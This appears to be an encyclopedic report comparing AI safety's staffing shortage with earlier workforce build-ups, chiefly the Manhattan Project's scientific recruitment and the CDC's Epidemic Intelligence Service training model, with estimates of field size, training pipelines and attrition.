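# Workforce shortages in cybersecurity and other fields as precedents for AI safety

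## What a workforce shortage is and why AI safety looks to earlier ones

Economists say there is a workforce shortage when employers want more workers at the current wage than are willing to work for it. They disagree about what evidence shows a shortage, and many of their tests look at changes in wages. In ordinary use, the term is much broader and includes jobs that nobody has the money to create.

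AI safety, which has roughly a thousand people, is one of the newer fields where employers report a shortage. Many people in the field want it to grow several-fold within a few years. They point to times when a government or an industry built up a specialized workforce in a hurry for the Manhattan Project (which made the first atomic bombs), nuclear regulation, pandemic response, and cybersecurity. Some of these build-ups took months and others decades. The American drive to train more physicists after 1957 ended in a surplus.

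### AI safety work and the people who do it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. On the technical side, alignment researchers try to make a system do what its developers intend, interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, and evaluators test what a model can do and how it might go wrong. The rest of the field writes policy, drafts standards and lobbies governments. People in the field work for AI companies, universities, government institutes and many small nonprofits.

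The latest estimate for the whole field, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one), 600 of them technical and 500 non-technical. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. In 2017 there were only a few dozen, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. There may be no reliable number for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, lists one among the things its author wanted but could not find.

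The 2025 count of 1,100 is a rough estimate. The figure for each organization is what the post calls "an intuitive guess", based on the staff page, LinkedIn and published research. For OpenAI, that figure was 25 people, 15 technical and 10 in governance. In March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) emphasized how few people work on making AI safe, yet it counted about 373 at four companies, some 200 of them at OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, have full-time AI safety jobs, which would be almost the entire field by the 2025 count. These sources are evidently counting different things, and a looser definition could easily double the total.

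Advocates of fast growth worry mainly about the pace of AI. The 2025 analysis estimated that technical safety staff were growing by 21% a year, and a reader replied that research on making AI more capable seemed to be growing by 30 to 40%. New laws may add to the demand. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring outside audits of AI companies, and a bill in the Massachusetts legislature would require independent assessments of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin (2026) reported in November, in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, that too few people have the right skills to staff the auditors for a regime that strict. Training more may take longer than many expect.

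Writers were already comparing AI safety to earlier projects in May 2023, when Salon published *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023). In August 2026 *Industrializing a small field* drew a narrower lesson from the Manhattan Project, that funders should recruit senior people from neighbouring fields instead of waiting for applications. Often, though, writers compare only size. When readers of the 2025 headcount argued over how small 1,100 was, its author cited the Apollo programme (about 400,000 people), the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the law of universal gravitation (one, Newton). The author used ChatGPT to estimate the size of the modern projects, but even accurate totals are little help to someone trying to assemble that many researchers without knowing where the earlier ones came from, how long they took to train and what became of them.

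### Four meanings of "shortage"

A hypothetical laboratory that tests AI models employs ten qualified testers and has money for thirteen. Its director estimates that twenty could test every model companies ask it to examine. One of the three open posts is a routine job that the laboratory will fill within the month. The other two are for senior testers who can design new tests. Two hundred people, nearly all recent graduates, have applied for the senior posts, and the director has rejected them all.

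The laboratory is short of three people, or ten, or two, or seven, depending on the meaning.

| Meaning | What it counts | At the laboratory | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Funded posts that an employer is trying to fill now | 3 | Quicker hiring, better pay, more suitable applicants |
| Workforce gap | Workers an organization says it needs minus those it has, funded or not | 10 | More staff, or a lower estimate of need |
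| Lack of particular skills | Posts that stay open because applicants cannot do one specific thing | 2 | Experienced recruits, or promotion and training of current staff |
| Lack of money to hire | Workers an organization says it needs but has no budget for | 7 | Funding |

The numbers overlap, so they should not be added together. A remedy for one shortage also will not fix another. A course that produced fifty more graduates would not fill the two senior posts or fund the seven missing ones. A grant for seven new posts would immediately raise the laboratory's vacancies from three to ten without changing the supply of testers.

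Real AI safety organizations report all four. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates new AI models, has vacancies. It had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering up to $503,000 a year. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relays, in Chinese, an interview in which METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find the people. An economist might not call this a shortage, because METR's full offer is lower than the salary suggests. Its president, Chris Painter, said its salaries are close to those at AI companies but come without the stock.

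In the same interview, METR researcher Neev Parikh wished the field were ten times its present size. Based on the 2025 count, that is a workforce gap of nearly 10,000 people, and almost none of those jobs exist.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which designs standards for audits of AI companies, shows how a lack of money can limit hiring. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The full budget is about $460,000 per person per year with all costs included, so a modest shortfall in donations removes several posts.

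The evidence on skills is the most detailed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that many openings for generalists, the people who run programmes and operations, draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Junior researchers are plentiful, but senior researchers, research managers and heads of operations are scarce. Grantmakers are scarce too. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety should go, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to examine them.

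### How a workforce grows

Whichever meaning is in play, the number of qualified people follows a simple identity:

*qualified staff next year = qualified staff this year + trainees who qualify − qualified staff who leave*

This is true by definition for any workforce. It is useful because anyone with a plan for growth has to say which term the plan would change, and by when.

The second term depends on the time to qualify, which runs from hiring to unsupervised work. Attrition is the share of a workforce that leaves in a year by resigning, retiring or failing training. Resignations and retirements increase the last term of the identity, while training failures reduce the term before it.

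Suppose a donor now pays for all twenty posts at the invented laboratory. Each January it hires five beginners, four of whom qualify after two years. A fifth of the qualified testers leave every year. After one year the laboratory has eight qualified testers, fewer than it started with. After two years it has about ten, and after four it has fourteen. The number eventually levels off near twenty, where the four who leave each year offset the four who qualify. Cutting departures from a fifth to a tenth would give the laboratory about seventeen testers after four years, with no extra trainees.

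Even that is optimistic, because the testers also have to teach. In the second year, the laboratory's eight testers supervise up to ten trainees. If each trainee takes up a fifth of a tester's time, the laboratory does the work of six people that year, although its payroll has nearly doubled.

AI safety is training a very large number of people for its size. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships (short programmes of supervised research) in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in the field in 2025. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If only half of the 2026 fellows took jobs in the field, it would need to double its posts in a year to employ them.

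However, finishing a fellowship does not necessarily qualify someone for a job. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that because experienced researchers are scarce, organizations have to choose recruits who can already work with little supervision. Sources disagree somewhat about where the constraint begins. Boyd Kane argues, as summarized in *Industrializing a small field*, that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because they cannot find enough mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which may mean, at least in policy programmes, that too few applicants meet the bar. Kane's account fits better with what hiring managers told Teichman.

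When workers take a long time to qualify, a field can fill posts through conversion, which means recruiting experts from a related field instead of training beginners. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there*, tried to measure how many such people AI safety could draw from consulting firms. They found 403 firms that offered machine-learning services, with 3.3 million employees in total, and used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of those employees could do technical machine-learning research. The central estimate was 1,121, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

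They also approached 97 companies, not all of them from that list, about a paid engagement. Twenty applied, and eight took a three-day trial that involved building and testing a method for making a model forget chosen data. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation for AI safety work, and three of those scored above 90%. So people who could do this work exist outside the field, in numbers comparable to the field itself. But even the very good firms preferred to have an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, set the purpose of the work. Converting such firms to safety work saves years of technical training, but it still takes time from the senior people who are hardest to find.

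Surge staffing, the rapid temporary expansion of a workforce to meet an emergency, mostly borrows people who are already qualified, so the limit is how quickly they can be hired. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) found that even the expedited ways of bringing an outside expert into US federal service routinely take three to six months. The highest security clearances can take more than a year. The institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of AI specialists who would get their clearances and train together before any crisis. The institute argues that permanently employing hundreds of them at private-sector salaries would cost too much.

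### The earlier cases

Four questions apply to every precedent: how people measured the need, what they tried, how fast it worked, and what remained afterwards. In order of when each began, the cases are:

- **The Manhattan Project and its forerunners, 1940–1946.** The project itself began in 1942, when the US Army took over work that civilian committees had started. It recruited scientists who had already trained, which makes it a test of conversion with great urgency and ample money.
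- **The Epidemic Intelligence Service, since 1951.** This American programme trains disease investigators through supervised fieldwork, much as AI safety fellowships try to train researchers.
- **Science training after Sputnik, 1957–1975.** The United States expanded the training of physicists after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and enough time has passed to see what happened when demand fell.
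- **Air traffic controllers, since 1981.** The American government dismissed its striking controllers and had to replace them in a job with a long certification process, so time to qualify and attrition are unusually easy to see.
- **Intelligence analysts and linguists, after September 2001.** Agencies with new money needed rare skills at once, from people who could also pass a security check.
- **Nuclear regulators, since 2005.** They oversee a hazardous technology whose builders compete for the same experts, which is close to the position of an AI auditor.
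- **Cybersecurity.** It is the nearest neighbour in subject matter and has the most famous workforce-gap figures, yet many beginners could not find jobs.
- **Public health and drug regulation during COVID-19.** Here surge staffing met a real emergency.
- **Government pay for scarce technical specialists.** Agencies have tried special salaries for people whom private employers also want, which tests how far money alone can go.

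## The Manhattan Project, 1940–1946: recruiting scientists already trained

Most of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists were physicists, chemists and engineers who moved to it from established careers. The Army had a working bomb within three years of taking charge in August 1942. Many of the same people had been available since 1939, when the government first took an interest in uranium, but it made little use of them for nearly two years.

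### The report in the safe

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) begins in October 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs briefed President Franklin Roosevelt on a letter from Albert Einstein warning that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium. Physicists had known for less than a year that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, releasing energy and more neutrons. By March 1940, researchers at Columbia and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up 1 part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb would need fast neutrons, but nobody had enough concentrated uranium-235 to test whether they would sustain a chain reaction.

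British scientists then calculated that a bomb would take only a few kilograms of uranium, rather than the tons estimated earlier. They sent their report to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, but he put it in his safe and did not show it to the members. In the summer of 1941, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States and visited one person after another until influential people paid attention.

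*Industrializing a small field*, the August 2026 post that draws lessons for AI safety from this history, gives more of the credit to Vannevar Bush. Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, went to Roosevelt for authority and money to organize military research. He then personally recruited Karl Compton, president of MIT; James Conant, president of Harvard; Richard Tolman, dean of the graduate school at Caltech; and Frank Jewett, president of the National Academy of Sciences and chairman of Bell Labs. Through them he drew physicists from across the country into war work.

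Bush won Roosevelt's backing in June 1940, a year before Oliphant's trip, and his new organization took over the Uranium Committee. The British report therefore sat in a safe inside the organization that Bush had built to move quickly. Recruiting well-connected leaders did not help much while one official could delay the evidence.

### How the scientists were found

The Army created the Manhattan District in August 1942 to run the project. The District's own personnel history, which covers the period up to the end of 1946, is the fullest account of its hiring, but a separate volume covers Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The two largest sites were the Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which concentrated uranium-235, and the Hanford Engineer Works in Washington State, which made plutonium.

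The government recruited many of the leading scientists through research contracts with universities such as Chicago, Columbia and California. The university assigned its own staff to the work, hired others and billed the government for their salaries. Companies did much the same. Du Pont, which built and ran Hanford, moved managers and technical staff there from other parts of its business. Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the Oak Ridge plants, drew on its factory in Kingsport and on Eastman Kodak in Rochester. A contract could therefore bring in people who had already worked together, along with someone to manage them.

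When a contractor wanted someone who worked for a firm outside the project, it asked the employer to release them. The District vouched that the work was vital, and large chemical companies often agreed. If an employer refused, the District could go to the War Manpower Commission, which controlled civilian hiring and could declare the person available anyway. Samuel Arnold also ran a recruiting programme for technical staff at colleges and universities.

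To find people it did not already know about, the District could consult the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, which the government had begun compiling in 1940, before the United States entered the war. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), the Roster's office had received 1,590 requests for specialists by late November 1942 and had supplied 136,593 names. By January 1946 the Roster listed about 400,000 people. The names went to the whole war effort, including agriculture, and the Manhattan District used the Roster mainly to look up scientists who were already in the military. AI safety has no such register, so Schons and colleagues had to use LinkedIn instead.

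Keeping young scientists was harder than finding them, because the armed forces wanted them too. The law did not allow blanket exemptions from the draft, so thousands of local boards decided cases one by one. Contractors could not tell a board what a 23-year-old chemist was working on or why it mattered. At first the Manhattan District mostly left contractors to manage on their own, although General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, intervened for 31 young scientists and technicians.

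In December 1943, after the rules had tightened, the District took over the handling of draft deferment requests. Contractors now sent each request to the District, where staff experienced with the draft system checked it against the current rules. Three Army officers reviewed the case and advised the District Engineer, who made a recommendation to the draft authorities. Between January and May 1944, the draft boards deferred 566 scientists under 22. By the end of 1946 the District had approved 61,219 applications, including renewals. This total is a poor guide to how many scientists it kept, because it includes construction workers and plant operators, as well as 14,904 applications for men whom the Army had already rejected or passed only for limited service. The District supported those applications to have some hold over men who changed jobs or failed to turn up.

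When a deferment was impossible, the Army could draft a scientist and send him back to the same job as a soldier. It set up the Special Engineer Detachment for this purpose in May 1943, with room for 334 men. Recruiters soon looked for other soldiers with technical training by interviewing students in the Army's college programme and men in camps around the country, and by asking universities and companies for the names of recent graduates and former employees who had joined up. By the time the first bomb fell on Japan, the Manhattan District had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men, according to the summary of its history (a later chapter gives the figure as more than 3,500). Over 1,800 men of the detachment were at Los Alamos by 1945.

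The Army kept these men in uniform partly for secrecy and partly because discharging them in wartime to take civilian jobs would have caused resentment. The District's draft office recorded only one case in which a contractor lost a man it needed because neither a deferment nor a military posting could keep him.

Tennessee Eastman could not find enough civilian engineers to start up its plant at Oak Ridge, so from March 1944 the Navy also lent the project junior officers with degrees in engineering, chemistry or physics. There were more than 140 of them by July. The Navy withdrew them as civilian replacements arrived, and only 17 were left at the end of 1945.

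### Pay and priority

Wartime rules generally limited pay rises to 15% above January 1941 rates. University scientists probably got the largest increases of anyone on the project. Their university salaries had been low, but had covered only nine or ten months of work a year and had come with academic freedom, book royalties, lecture fees and some prestige. On the project they worked long hours, in secret, alongside people from industry who earned more. District officials thought some of the scientists were asking too much, but paid them because the project could not succeed without them.

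Contractors also needed engineers and managers who knew how to design and run large plants. About 150 of them earned between $9,000 and $26,500 a year, at a time when any salary above $9,000 required special approval.

The scientists continued to complain about pay and conditions, and in March 1946 a committee under Professor Loomis of the University of Illinois recommended further increases. By then the wartime hiring controls, which had limited how far employers could outbid one another for staff, had ended, and the laboratories were accusing one another of poaching.

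The project also had first claim on labour, although this mattered more for construction workers than for physicists. Early in 1943 Clinton ran short of unskilled labourers, and by June it needed about 300 immediately. Employment offices in six southern states began sending every applicant to the project's interviewer before mentioning any other job. According to the Manhattan District's history, this was the first use of such a priority. The War Manpower Commission did not formally rank the project first in the country until 21 June 1944, the month the project's employment peaked. By then the priority could help more with replacing people who left than with expanding the workforce.

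Even this did not fill the vacancies in some trades. In June 1944 the two main sites needed 2,500 more electricians, and the electricians' union, the War Department and Groves arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days each. Getting them took two months. Later that year Los Alamos needed 190 machinists and toolmakers. Teams of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent found them within a month. The teams could take workers from other urgent war work even if their employers objected.

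### How many of them were scientists

Most of the workers poured concrete, fitted pipes or watched dials, so the project's total size is a poor basis for comparison with a research field. The National Academies estimate that between 500,000 and 600,000 people worked on the project at some point, four or five times the number working on it at its peak. The military total below is also from the National Academies. The other figures below come from the Manhattan District's monthly employment tables and its survey of the main contracts.

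| Group | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who worked on the project at any time | 500,000–600,000 | 1942–1947 |
| Contractors' employees at their peak | 125,310 | June 1944 |
| Construction workers at their peak | about 90,000 | April 1944 |
| Plant operators and research staff at their peak | about 69,000 | May 1945 |
| Military personnel at their peak | about 5,600 | 1945 |
| Laboratory and research staff on the main contracts | 4,157 | December 1946 |

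The last row is the closest of these to a count of scientists, but it is rough because it includes technicians and dates from after the war, when the laboratories had lost some people and gained others. Those 4,157 people were only 13% of the 32,929 on those contracts, even though nearly all the construction workers had left by then. If AI safety has about 1,100 people, a fair comparison is with a research staff of a few thousand. On that basis, the field is perhaps a quarter of the size of the Manhattan Project, rather than a hundredth.

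### Turnover at Hanford and Oak Ridge

Hanford lost about 20% of its construction workforce each month between April and June 1944, and Clinton lost 17% a month from February to April. At those rates, each site would have lost about twice as many workers in a year as it employed. Turnover was lower among Tennessee Eastman's plant operators, nearly 7% of whom left each month in early 1945. These figures cover construction and plant workers, so they do not measure attrition among scientists.

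The sites were remote and crowded, and secrecy kept managers from telling people why the work mattered. In exit interviews, the most common reason people gave for resigning from Hanford was illness, and dust had caused a quarter of the cases. Only 2 or 3% of those leaving construction jobs at either site cited their wages.

Pay seems to have mattered more than that. Against Groves's advice, Du Pont cut the working week at Hanford to 48 hours in August 1943, which reduced overtime. Departures rose sharply among steamfitters, electricians and other scarce trades. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, after which fewer people left and recruitment picked up. The District concluded that longer hours with more take-home pay often worked better than exit interviews or big recruiting drives. Hanford also paid mechanics a bonus equal to the cost of their journey there after three months of good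 attendance, and the same again after six.

As a penalty, someone who left while the project still needed them could be barred from other work for sixty days. From December 1944, a man who left his job without his draft board's consent could be drafted, even if the Army had found him unfit.

Most of the workforce left as quickly as it had come. Contractors employed 41,060 people at the end of 1946, about a third of the peak, and some 38,000 of them were in operations and research. When plants closed, the District tried to move their scientists and technicians to its other sites. On 1 January 1947 it handed everything over to the new Atomic Energy Commission, including laboratories at Los Alamos, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. Those laboratories still needed physicists, as did the universities that would train the next generation.

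### What made it fast

The Manhattan Project's first advantage was that it could recruit physicists who had already completed their many years of training. Gosling writes that American physics was strong by the 1930s, above all in experiments, where researchers had learned to work in teams. Ernest Lawrence had built his first cyclotron, a machine for firing particles at atoms, in 1930, and his laboratory at Berkeley was the centre of the country's nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller had come as refugees from Europe. Britain later sent scientists to every part of the project.

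However, "already trained" describes the leaders better than their assistants. Converting trained scientists to the work gave the project people who could teach, but it still needed beginners. According to the Manhattan District's history, a large share of the technical recruits had to learn the work after they arrived because it was so unlike anything they had done before. Industry had already taken most of the experienced people, and the District relied heavily on recent graduates. It believed that, apart from a fairly small number of professors, only recent graduates had any chance of learning the new processes.

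The project benefited from having a problem that was easy to state. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to the first scientists at Los Alamos. He began with the goal, a practical weapon that released energy through a chain reaction of fast neutrons, then explained what physicists had measured and what they still had to find out. Edward Condon wrote up the lectures as the *Los Alamos Primer*, and the laboratory gave copies to later arrivals. Nobody yet knew whether a bomb would work, but a chemist or an engineer could read a couple of dozen pages and see where to start. Alignment research has no agreed theory and no close equivalent of the *Primer* to give newcomers.

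The project also had a single customer, the Army, which had a large budget and knew what it wanted. The Army reimbursed its contractors' costs and did not need to persuade several funders that a job was worth creating.

The role of compulsion is harder to judge. It clearly mattered in construction, where the project took workers from other employers and still struggled to keep them, and it also kept young researchers in the laboratories. But it probably mattered less in recruiting the leaders. Bush began bringing them in during 1940, almost two years before the War Manpower Commission existed, and many of the refugees already believed that Germany might build a bomb first.

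Germany and Britain provide partial evidence that trained physicists and a known principle were not enough without organization and money. German scientists had discovered fission, and their government had many ways to compel people. Yet Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and Gosling reports that its government never developed a coherent strategy. Britain had done much of the early theory but could not afford a full programme while fighting for survival.

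### "Lessons from Vannevar" and AI safety

The August 2026 post "Industrializing a small field: Lessons from Vannevar" calls waiting for applications a "pull" mindset. It argues that funders should "push" instead, by deciding what research they need, finding people who do similar work, and asking what it would take for them to switch. The post predicts that much more money will soon reach the field and that the current application system will not be able to absorb it.

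The main example is AI verification, which means checking whether a company or country is keeping to an agreement about AI. Researchers in this small field have adopted an idea from cryptography, the "covert adversary", who will cheat only if there is a good enough chance of getting away with it. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed the idea years earlier. *Industrializing a small field* found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered them money to continue. The UK's Alignment Project does fund cryptographers, but only one of its grants is explicitly for verification. Funders now tend to recruit individuals into small programmes. The post recommends instead offering whole computer science groups grants large enough to change what they work on.

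The Manhattan Project's record supports much of this. Bush approached people who could speak for large institutions, and the government then gave those institutions contracts. The project's leading scientists did not answer advertisements. The verification example is also well chosen, because a funder could tell a cryptographer fairly precisely what the problem was. The author found no public sign of an approach, but someone may still have made one, and a funder could settle this by email.

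The comparison is weaker on whether the scientists contacted will accept. A physicist in 1942 was choosing between war jobs, and a young one might be choosing between a laboratory and the infantry. A computer scientist today can say no, and so can their university, without a commission overruling it. Even during the war, academics needed large pay rises to move, and AI safety funders have to compete with AI companies that can offer stock. Active recruitment also takes up grantmakers' time, which is already scarce.

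The post reasonably uses the story of the safe to show that somebody has to approach people directly. But the story also raises another difficulty, because Briggs was one of very few gatekeepers in his field, as AI safety's grantmakers are now. If funders do start approaching research groups directly, it would be sensible to let more than one person approve funding.

They could also copy the project's system of releases, but make it voluntary. A professor unwilling to give up a permanent post might accept two years away from teaching if a funder paid the university for a replacement and paid the professor's research group to come along.

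## The Epidemic Intelligence Service since 1951: training by supervised fieldwork

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) is a two-year programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American federal public health agency. It trains people to investigate disease outbreaks, mainly by sending them to investigate real ones. The founder of the EIS found almost no trained epidemiologists, the scientists who study how disease spreads through populations, to hire, whereas the Manhattan Project could recruit physicists whom universities had already trained.

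### Two interested doctors

CDC opened in Atlanta in 1946 as the Communicable Disease Center, the successor to a wartime campaign against malaria. It wanted to help the states with epidemics of every kind, but most of its staff were malaria specialists, entomologists and engineers (Kelsey 2006, *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive*). In 1949 it hired Alexander Langmuir, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, to build the epidemiology branch it lacked. The country had few epidemiologists, and nearly all of them already had jobs. Langmuir found only "two young physicians who were genuinely interested but totally untrained".

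A failed search is a crude measure of a shortage, but it does show that there were jobs and nobody qualified to fill them. Langmuir decided to train beginners.

The Korean War made money available for the service. Langmuir had served since 1947 on a secret committee on biological warfare, and in 1950 he joined another that advised the government on civil defence. In *Early publications on BW theory*, a memo written about forty years later, he recalled trying to persuade doctors and microbiologists to discuss the subject at all. He believed the threat was real, but he also saw that "germ warfare" funds could pay for a service the states needed anyway, because officers could learn to investigate a deliberate epidemic by practising on ordinary ones. The first class began in the summer of 1951.

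No biological attack came in the 1950s, and the civil defence programme that Langmuir had advised declined. The EIS survived because the states kept asking for help. In 1952, its first full year, its officers answered more than 200 calls.

The draft also helped the EIS recruit. From 1950 the government could conscript doctors, but they could serve in the Public Health Service, which included CDC, instead of the armed forces. A young doctor could therefore spend two years investigating epidemics rather than working at an Army hospital. This probably explains some of the early enthusiasm for the EIS, though it is hard to say how much. After the draft ended in 1973, the EIS had to rely on volunteers, and it continued to attract them. The classes of 1991 to 1996 produced 430 graduates, about 72 a year.

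### How the training works

The first classes consisted almost entirely of physicians. CDC now also admits veterinarians, nurses, physician assistants, pharmacists, dentists and scientists with doctorates. Clinicians must hold an American licence to practise, and CDC strongly encourages them to have a master's degree or a year's experience in public health. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) lists 23 doctoral scientists, 15 physicians, five veterinarians, three pharmacists and a nurse in the class of 2025.

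EIS fellows start with a month-long course in July. In Langmuir's day, its main purpose was to teach doctors who were used to treating one patient at a time to think of a population as the patient, so it included a good deal of statistics. Fellows now also take two one-week courses, but classroom teaching takes up only about 10% of the two-year program, according to CDC's *What Fellows Do*.

Each officer then joins a host, either a CDC unit or a state or local health department. In the system Langmuir designed, officers named their three preferred posts, and the programme's leaders matched these preferences with CDC's needs. Of the 95 officers in the classes of 2024 and 2025, 53 worked at CDC's own sites and nearly all the rest at health departments.

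When a state wants help with an outbreak, it formally invites CDC, which sends a team that usually includes at least one officer from outside that state. A specialist at headquarters supervises. Langmuir modelled this on the teaching hospital, where an intern is directly responsible for the patient but can consult senior doctors. He thought that even inexperienced people could do the work if he chose them well and kept in regular touch. In 1950, before the EIS existed, CDC sent thirty people to a polio outbreak in one Ohio county and concluded that one person who could call for help would have been better.

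An investigation of Reye's syndrome, a dangerous childhood illness that follows flu or chickenpox, shows how the arrangement can work. Karen Starko, an EIS officer posted to the Arizona health department, was following a flu outbreak in which seven children developed the syndrome. Because she was close to the patients, she could ask detailed questions about their treatment, and she noticed that they had taken aspirin more often than children without the syndrome. Unsure what to make of this, she called Lawrence Schonberger, a deputy branch chief in Atlanta, who knew that CDC had already collected data in Ohio and suggested comparing her finding with them. Those data and a new study in Michigan confirmed the link. CDC published the first report in 1980, and aspirin makers began adding warning labels in 1986.

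Officers must also analyse health data, evaluate a system for tracking disease, write papers and present their work. At the annual conference, Langmuir gave each speaker ten minutes and the audience another ten for questions. He usually mentioned something he liked about the investigation before asking harder questions.

This kind of training needs a steady supply of real problems that a beginner can make progress on within weeks, and CDC had plenty. In the early years the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had first refusal on outbreaks and wanted only the interesting ones, which left the rest for the EIS. Langmuir thought even false alarms were good practice.

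### What happened to the graduates

About 90% of EIS graduates continue in public health, according to CDC. Many would presumably have stayed in the field without the EIS, since they had applied to a public health programme and explained why it was a logical step in their careers. Of the 47 officers in the class of 2025, 32 already had a master's degree in public health.

CDC turned down 234 people for the class of 2026, and some of them must have come very close to getting in. Comparing what those applicants did next with what the officers who only just got in did would give a much better estimate of what the two years add.

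CDC's survey of recent graduates has the same weakness. In 2023 CDC wrote to 200 people who had finished one, three or five years earlier, and 156 replied. CDC's *What's Next?* reports that 87% of those who answered the question had gained a promotion or more responsibility in the past year or two, but such advances are common at that stage of a career.

In *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, Winquist and colleagues (2022) listed everyone who had held any of five kinds of senior post, mostly between 2000 and 2016, and checked the names against the list of EIS graduates.

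| Post | Holders | EIS graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Director of CDC (since 1953) | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Director of a CDC centre | 50 | 29 (58%) |
| State epidemiologist | 175 | 61 (35%) |
| Adviser to a foreign training programme | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| CDC epidemiologist posted to a health department | 78 | 70 (90%) |

The EIS clearly supplies a large share of the people who run American epidemiology. However, CDC fills several of these posts and may simply prefer people it has trained. The study also lacks career histories for the thousands of graduates who never held one of the five jobs, so it can't be used to estimate a graduate's chance of becoming a leader.

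The best evidence comes from *Evaluation of field training in the epidemic intelligence service* (Moolenaar and Thacker, 2004), which covers the 430 graduates of the 1991 to 1996 classes. Of the 117 officers who had spent at least their second year at a state or local health department, 27.4% took their first job after the program at one, compared with 7.0% of the 313 based at headquarters. The ratio is 3.9 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 6.4), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

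Preference is a better explanation. Officers had a say in where they went, and someone who hoped to work for a state would naturally ask for a state post. Even so, the gap is large enough that the placement itself plausibly had some effect, since officers meet future employers there and learn how the job works. Hosting trainees looks like a sensible way for a short-staffed organization to recruit, although nearly three-quarters of the field officers took a first job elsewhere.

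*Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen et al., 2016) counted 807 investigations between 2005 and 2014 for which a state, another agency or a foreign government had formally requested help. The 698 officers who took part made 1,522 trips, an average of just over two each. Almost half the investigations led to a publication, and journal articles typically appeared more than two years later. None of these studies measures how effectively the officers stopped disease.

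These figures show that the trainees did a lot of real work, but not whether the outbreaks ended sooner than they would have if the states had managed alone or if CDC had sent experienced staff. Comparing outbreaks with and without EIS help would not show this either, because states tend to ask for help with the worst ones.

In 1955 some children who had received the new polio vaccine developed polio. *Alexander Duncan Langmuir* (Schultz and Schaffner, 2015) recounts how Langmuir's young staff traced the cases within days to vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories. The government probably could not have done that so quickly without people ready to go. But admirers of the programme naturally retell its successes, so a list of them doesn't show how often it succeeds.

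### The programmes abroad

Since 1980 CDC has helped other countries set up Field Epidemiology Training Programs on the same plan, with two years of supervised work for a health ministry or a similar body. By 2015, 48 programmes covered 60 countries and had more than 3,000 graduates. CDC often sent an experienced epidemiologist to help organize a new programme and mentor its trainees. More than half of these advisers were EIS graduates, so EIS was also training supervisors for the programmes abroad.

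The model's spread is some evidence that it does not depend on Langmuir's personality or on American institutions. It is weaker evidence that the training works, because governments may adopt a programme when CDC offers help with it. *Development of an impact evaluation framework and planning tool* (Flint, Jack and colleagues, 2025) found few published evaluations. Most described how a programme ran and what its trainees produced, and very few assessed whether it had a lasting effect on public health. Researchers were still working out how to measure such an effect after more than four decades.

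### Why it stayed small

The EIS produced 4,175 graduates in the roughly 75 years to February 2026, or about 57 per completed class. AI safety's research fellowships would produce a similar total in two years at their projected 2026 rate.

Money is one thing that limits class size. Infectious Disease News (2017) reported that budget concerns had reduced that year's class to 71, ten fewer than the year before, and that CDC intended to cut the next one as well. Supervision probably matters at least as much. Every officer needs a host with suitable work and someone experienced enough to notice when an investigation is going wrong. Most mentors and supervisors are EIS graduates, so the programme can expand its own teaching staff, but only after each class has finished and gained some experience. If the intake doubled in a single year, the same staff in Atlanta would have to advise twice as many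 beginners.

The two years also understate the time needed to train someone from scratch, because officers arrive with a medical degree, a doctorate or other professional training that took many years. The EIS teaches experts to do a related job, so it falls somewhere between training beginners and conversion. Its record provides little evidence of how well the same method would work with recent graduates without professional training.

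Small classes are still useful in an emergency. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, 46 officers took part in eight investigations in West Africa and the United States. A group that size can find out how a disease is spreading, but it cannot call every infected person's contacts during a pandemic, which is why states hired large numbers of contact tracers in 2020.

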